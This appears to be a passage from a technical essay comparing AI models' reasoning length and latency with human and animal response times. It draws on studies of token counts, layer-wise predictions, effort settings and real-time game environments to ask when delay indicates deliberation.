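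Parallel computation can make latency independent of effort. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), a model made many short attempts at mathematical proofs in parallel, and a checker looked for one that worked. On one set of problems, this matched the accuracy of a single long attempt with 6.5 times lower latency and 3.9 times fewer tokens in total. The parallel procedure finished sooner even though it resembles search more closely than a single long attempt does, since it generates several candidates, checks them and keeps a good one.

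The customer can also decide how long a model thinks, because every provider sells thinking as a setting (*Exstill*, 2026). When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting goes from 25 to 100, its average answer to a problem from a 2026 mathematics competition grows from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. If a person took more than twice as long over a problem, we would assume that they found it harder or were being more careful. Here the problems were the same, and the answers grew because the setting changed.

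### Environments that wait

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, call an environment synchronous if it does not change until the agent acts. Most coding and computer-use tasks are like this, and so is chess without a clock. In these tasks, a model can write 10,000 tokens before a trivial command without any penalty in the task.

A long pause is weaker evidence of deliberation in an AI policy than in an animal. The Sokoban network's pacing was informative partly because each extra move slightly reduced its reward. A language model in a synchronous environment has no such penalty for thinking at length about easy choices, unless its training penalised long answers.

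Many policies couldn't adjust their thinking time even if delay were penalised. Leela's network, for example, takes equally long over every position, so its response time doesn't indicate how difficult a position is.

### Practice without learning

Practice makes animals faster and can turn an action into a habit. If a rat runs a maze faster every week, it may have stopped considering where the turns lead.

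Practice doesn't change a policy with frozen weights the way it changes a person or an animal. After 10,000 deliveries, a robot's network has the same weights as on its first day. If the robot has become faster, the likely causes are new hardware, a software update or something stored in its memory, such as a list of routes that worked. Any habits in the weights formed during training, possibly before the robot made its first real delivery. Whether a policy does a task by habit therefore depends on how often similar situations came up in training, and the number of times it has done the task in use is a poor guide.

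The comparison with animals is still sensible for systems that keep learning. When Labiosa and Hanna let their reactive networks learn from the planner, the system planned less and reacted more with practice, much as the theory of habit predicts. However, the number of weight updates is a better measure of practice for such a system than the number of days.

### Commitment without muscles

A person swinging a bat soon reaches a point where they can't stop, because the command has left the brain, the muscles have contracted, and the bat has momentum. A late change of mind may not show in the swing.

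A trained policy has no motor system to commit it to an action. It can choose "left" on one step and "right" on the next without having to brake in between. Commitment has to come from elsewhere, as in Sokoban, where the rules don't let the player pull a box out of a corner. Deleting a file may be just as final, though it takes no time or effort.

Software can also commit a policy to a course of action. The robot policy π0 executes five actions before it predicts again, so it may carry on for a few steps after its surroundings have changed. An engineer chose the number five and could set it to one, so this persistence should not be mistaken for a habit. Before interpreting persistence, an experimenter should find out when the policy could next change its action.

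A body also produces some of the behaviour that an observer might attribute to the brain. *Learning Body Models* (Hoffmann, 2021) recounts how early AI programs that manipulated symbols did well in abstract domains but had severe difficulty controlling robots in real time. Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots, concluded that explicit models hindered simple intelligence and that it was better "to use the world as its own model". Valentino Braitenberg described vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their motors. If the left light sensor drives the right wheel and the right sensor drives the left, the vehicle turns towards a lamp and seems to pursue a goal, although it never compares routes.

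An animal's quick and competent behaviour may depend a good deal on its limbs and surroundings. A software agent has no limbs to help it, so an animal and an agent that act equally fast don't necessarily do the same amount of computation.

### Reasoning length and human response times

Despite these failures, the time people need does predict something about language models. The best-known evidence comes from *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025). They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, then timed the people and counted the models' reasoning tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they didn't time the models because processing time depends more on the hardware than on how much reasoning a model does.

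The published version covers seven kinds of problem. Arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens, while puzzles with coloured grids took the most of both. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between human time and DeepSeek-R1's token count is 0.57 on average within a kind of problem and 0.97 across kinds. The correlation across kinds rests on only seven points. The correlation within kinds is more useful for judging individual decisions, and it leaves about two thirds of the variation in human times unexplained.

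Some of the match between human response times and model token counts could come from question length, because longer questions take people longer to read and may also lead a model to write more. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between question length and human response time, so it controlled for length. The match between people and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was still highly significant. This match does not extend to every task. With 50 made-up words, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found a positive relationship for the model o4-mini but no general correspondence between tokens and human times.

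In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) changed the length of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning or removed it, and accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also used about as many tokens to add single-digit numbers as double-digit ones, although people took longer to add double-digit numbers. Vankov and colleagues suggest that training paired harder problems with longer demonstrations, and that the models may simply reproduce this pattern.

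The experiment resembles putting people under time pressure, so it gives direct evidence on whether the written reasoning helps the model reach its answer. On these tasks, much of it apparently didn't. But a model doesn't need to write out a sum it can do in one forward pass, and the result may not hold for harder problems. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% with the higher effort setting, so the additional reasoning probably did help there.

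Hu and Wang defend the correlation between reasoning length and human times. They tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings on six tasks, and the correlation was positive in every case and nearly the same at every setting. The similarity across settings offers limited reassurance, because the setting barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly elsewhere, and similar lengths produce similar correlations. Their comparison of easier and harder sums is more informative. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, although this count ignores the size of the difference.

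They also cite evidence against simple copying. When smaller models learned to imitate the written reasoning of larger ones, the average correlation with human times dropped from 0.64 to 0.34, even though the smaller models kept the form of long reasoning. The drop is hard to explain if the correlation comes only from imitating long demonstrations, unless the smaller models imitated them badly.

Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens over problems, and that the effort setting acts mainly as an upper limit. If they are right, the decision to think longer may itself be reflexive. The model would recognise a type of problem and write the usual amount of text for it, whether or not that text compares consequences.

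The correlation therefore supports limited inferences from length. If the same model, with the same settings, writes three times as much about one problem as about a similar one, it has probably registered a difference in difficulty. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) notes that such correlations do not establish a connection between the algorithms humans and models use. They also don't show what the extra text is for. A model may keep writing because it is repeating itself, even where a person would stay with a puzzle because they were making progress.

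### Layers and human response times

Researchers have found similar correlations inside a single forward pass. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used the logit lens to read a preferred answer from each layer of 18 language models. In one task the models had to name capital cities. For some questions a better-known city was a plausible wrong answer, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for Illinois.

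On such questions, the medium-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, tended to favour the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one in later layers. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the wrong city throughout, while the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the right one throughout. Measures of how these outputs changed across layers helped to predict human accuracy, response times and typing behaviour beyond what the model's final output could alone.

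The same idea works for vision. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) recorded the layer at which a vision model first solved each trial. In averages over groups of trials, later layers corresponded to slower human responses, with a correlation of 0.80 and about 31 milliseconds of human time per layer. Controlling for the model's confidence reduced the correlation to 0.16, which was still statistically reliable. The two correlations may not be directly comparable, since the first uses averages.

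None of these models responds sooner when an early layer already contains the answer, because it still runs the remaining layers. Only the researchers' readings of the layers show that the answer was there early. A preference that changes between layers also doesn't have to involve predicted consequences. Recalling Chicago before Springfield, for example, is a conflict between two memories that can be resolved without planning.

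Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, study a language model whose equations contain a timestep that the network sets for each word. These timesteps help predict how long people look at a word, even after controlling for how surprising the word is. But the timestep is only a number in the calculation, and the computer takes no longer to process a word when its timestep is large than when it is small.

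### Worlds that keep moving

The comparison with animals becomes useful again when the environment keeps changing while the model reasons. Wen and colleagues built three games that advance after a fixed number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default, such as continuing straight ahead. Measuring time in tokens makes the results independent of hardware and ties the model's serial steps to environment steps, much as biology does in an animal.

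In one condition, a model could plan over several game steps before it acted. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step to 0.05 with 4,000. In Snake, it crashed into a wall because it followed a plan made for a position the snake had already left. Time pressure had little effect on another model, which had to answer within each step, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, partly because it went for the nearest food and trapped itself.

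Wen and colleagues propose a remedy called AgileThinker, which runs two models at once. One keeps planning while the other reads the unfinished plan and chooses an action before each deadline. Under the same increase in time pressure, AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison in real time, allowing six minutes per game step. That pace would put little time pressure on a person playing Snake, but it did on a model that needs thousands of tokens at 0.047 seconds each. In Snake, the planning model scored 0.04, the reactive model 0.37 and AgileThinker 0.45. Generating 8,000 tokens takes about six minutes at that speed, but would take eight seconds at 1,000 tokens per second.

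Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model under much tighter limits on Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game. The table shows how much reward each method lost when the interval between updates shrank from 400 tokens to 50.

| Method | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on an unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| Training in a world that waits | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| AgileThinker, built on that model | 60% | 52% |
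| Training with a fixed cap on reasoning | 43% | 54% |
| Full real-time training | 18% | 31% |

The full method lets the game continue during training and adds each new observation to the model's context while the model is still reasoning. It also limits the number of tokens per update, starting at 1,600 and cutting the limit by about a fifth every 40 training steps until it reaches 50 by the end of training.

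If a model sees the world only after each action, it can't re-plan for an approaching car until it has finished the reasoning that the car made obsolete. In Snake, with 200 tokens per update, showing the model each change as it happened raised its score on familiar tasks from 0.56 to 0.94. With 50 tokens, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.60 until the gradual schedule was added. *StreamingThinker* (2025) similarly lets a model reason while its input is still arriving.

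Schneider and colleagues also trained a policy that output only actions. Time pressure didn't affect it, but its reward was 28% lower on the unfamiliar tasks than on the familiar ones, while the drop was at most 10% for the methods that reasoned. This fits the expectation that learned responses work less well on unfamiliar tasks, although the evidence comes from one small model and one unfamiliar task per game.

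Robots face the same kind of deadline. A delivery robot moving at one metre per second travels 40 metres while the slow server produces 2,000 tokens, and two metres while the fast one does. If its motors need a new command every 20 milliseconds, even the fast server can produce only 20 tokens between commands, so the robot has to rely on learned responses or a plan it made earlier. As in Newell's scheme, we can use the deadline to calculate an upper limit on serial computation if we know the hardware's speed. The robot could still do a short look-ahead within one pass.

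### The cost of delay

Delay is a disadvantage in these cases, as it is for animals, but having a body is only one possible reason. Hunger, momentum and predators make waiting harmful for an animal, and traffic, moving opponents and a small penalty per move can do the same for software. Delay can also be harmless for a system with a body. For example, a robot arm in an empty workshop can plan for an hour if nobody needs the result.

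The penalty for thinking longer also has to affect the system's decisions. Providers bill customers for reasoning tokens, but the charge won't make a model think less unless training or a controller takes it into account. The models that Schneider and colleagues trained in a world that waited for them were severely penalised for delay in the test, but had never learned to respond to that penalty.

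In tasks that penalise delay, an experimenter can adapt the human time-pressure experiment by starting the policy repeatedly from the same saved position, in which the nearest apple leads into a trap, and varying the number of tokens before the snake moves. If the policy avoids the trap with 8,000 tokens but takes the apple with 500, the longer reasoning probably made the difference. If it avoids the trap at every limit, it may have learned to avoid such traps or may look ahead within a few forward passes. To find out which, the experimenter needs to change the task or use an intervention.

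Missing answers need to be counted separately. When Wen and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning at the limit, the model usually produced no valid action, and the game applied the default action. A snake that keeps going straight for this reason may look as if it is acting from habit, although the policy didn't choose the move.
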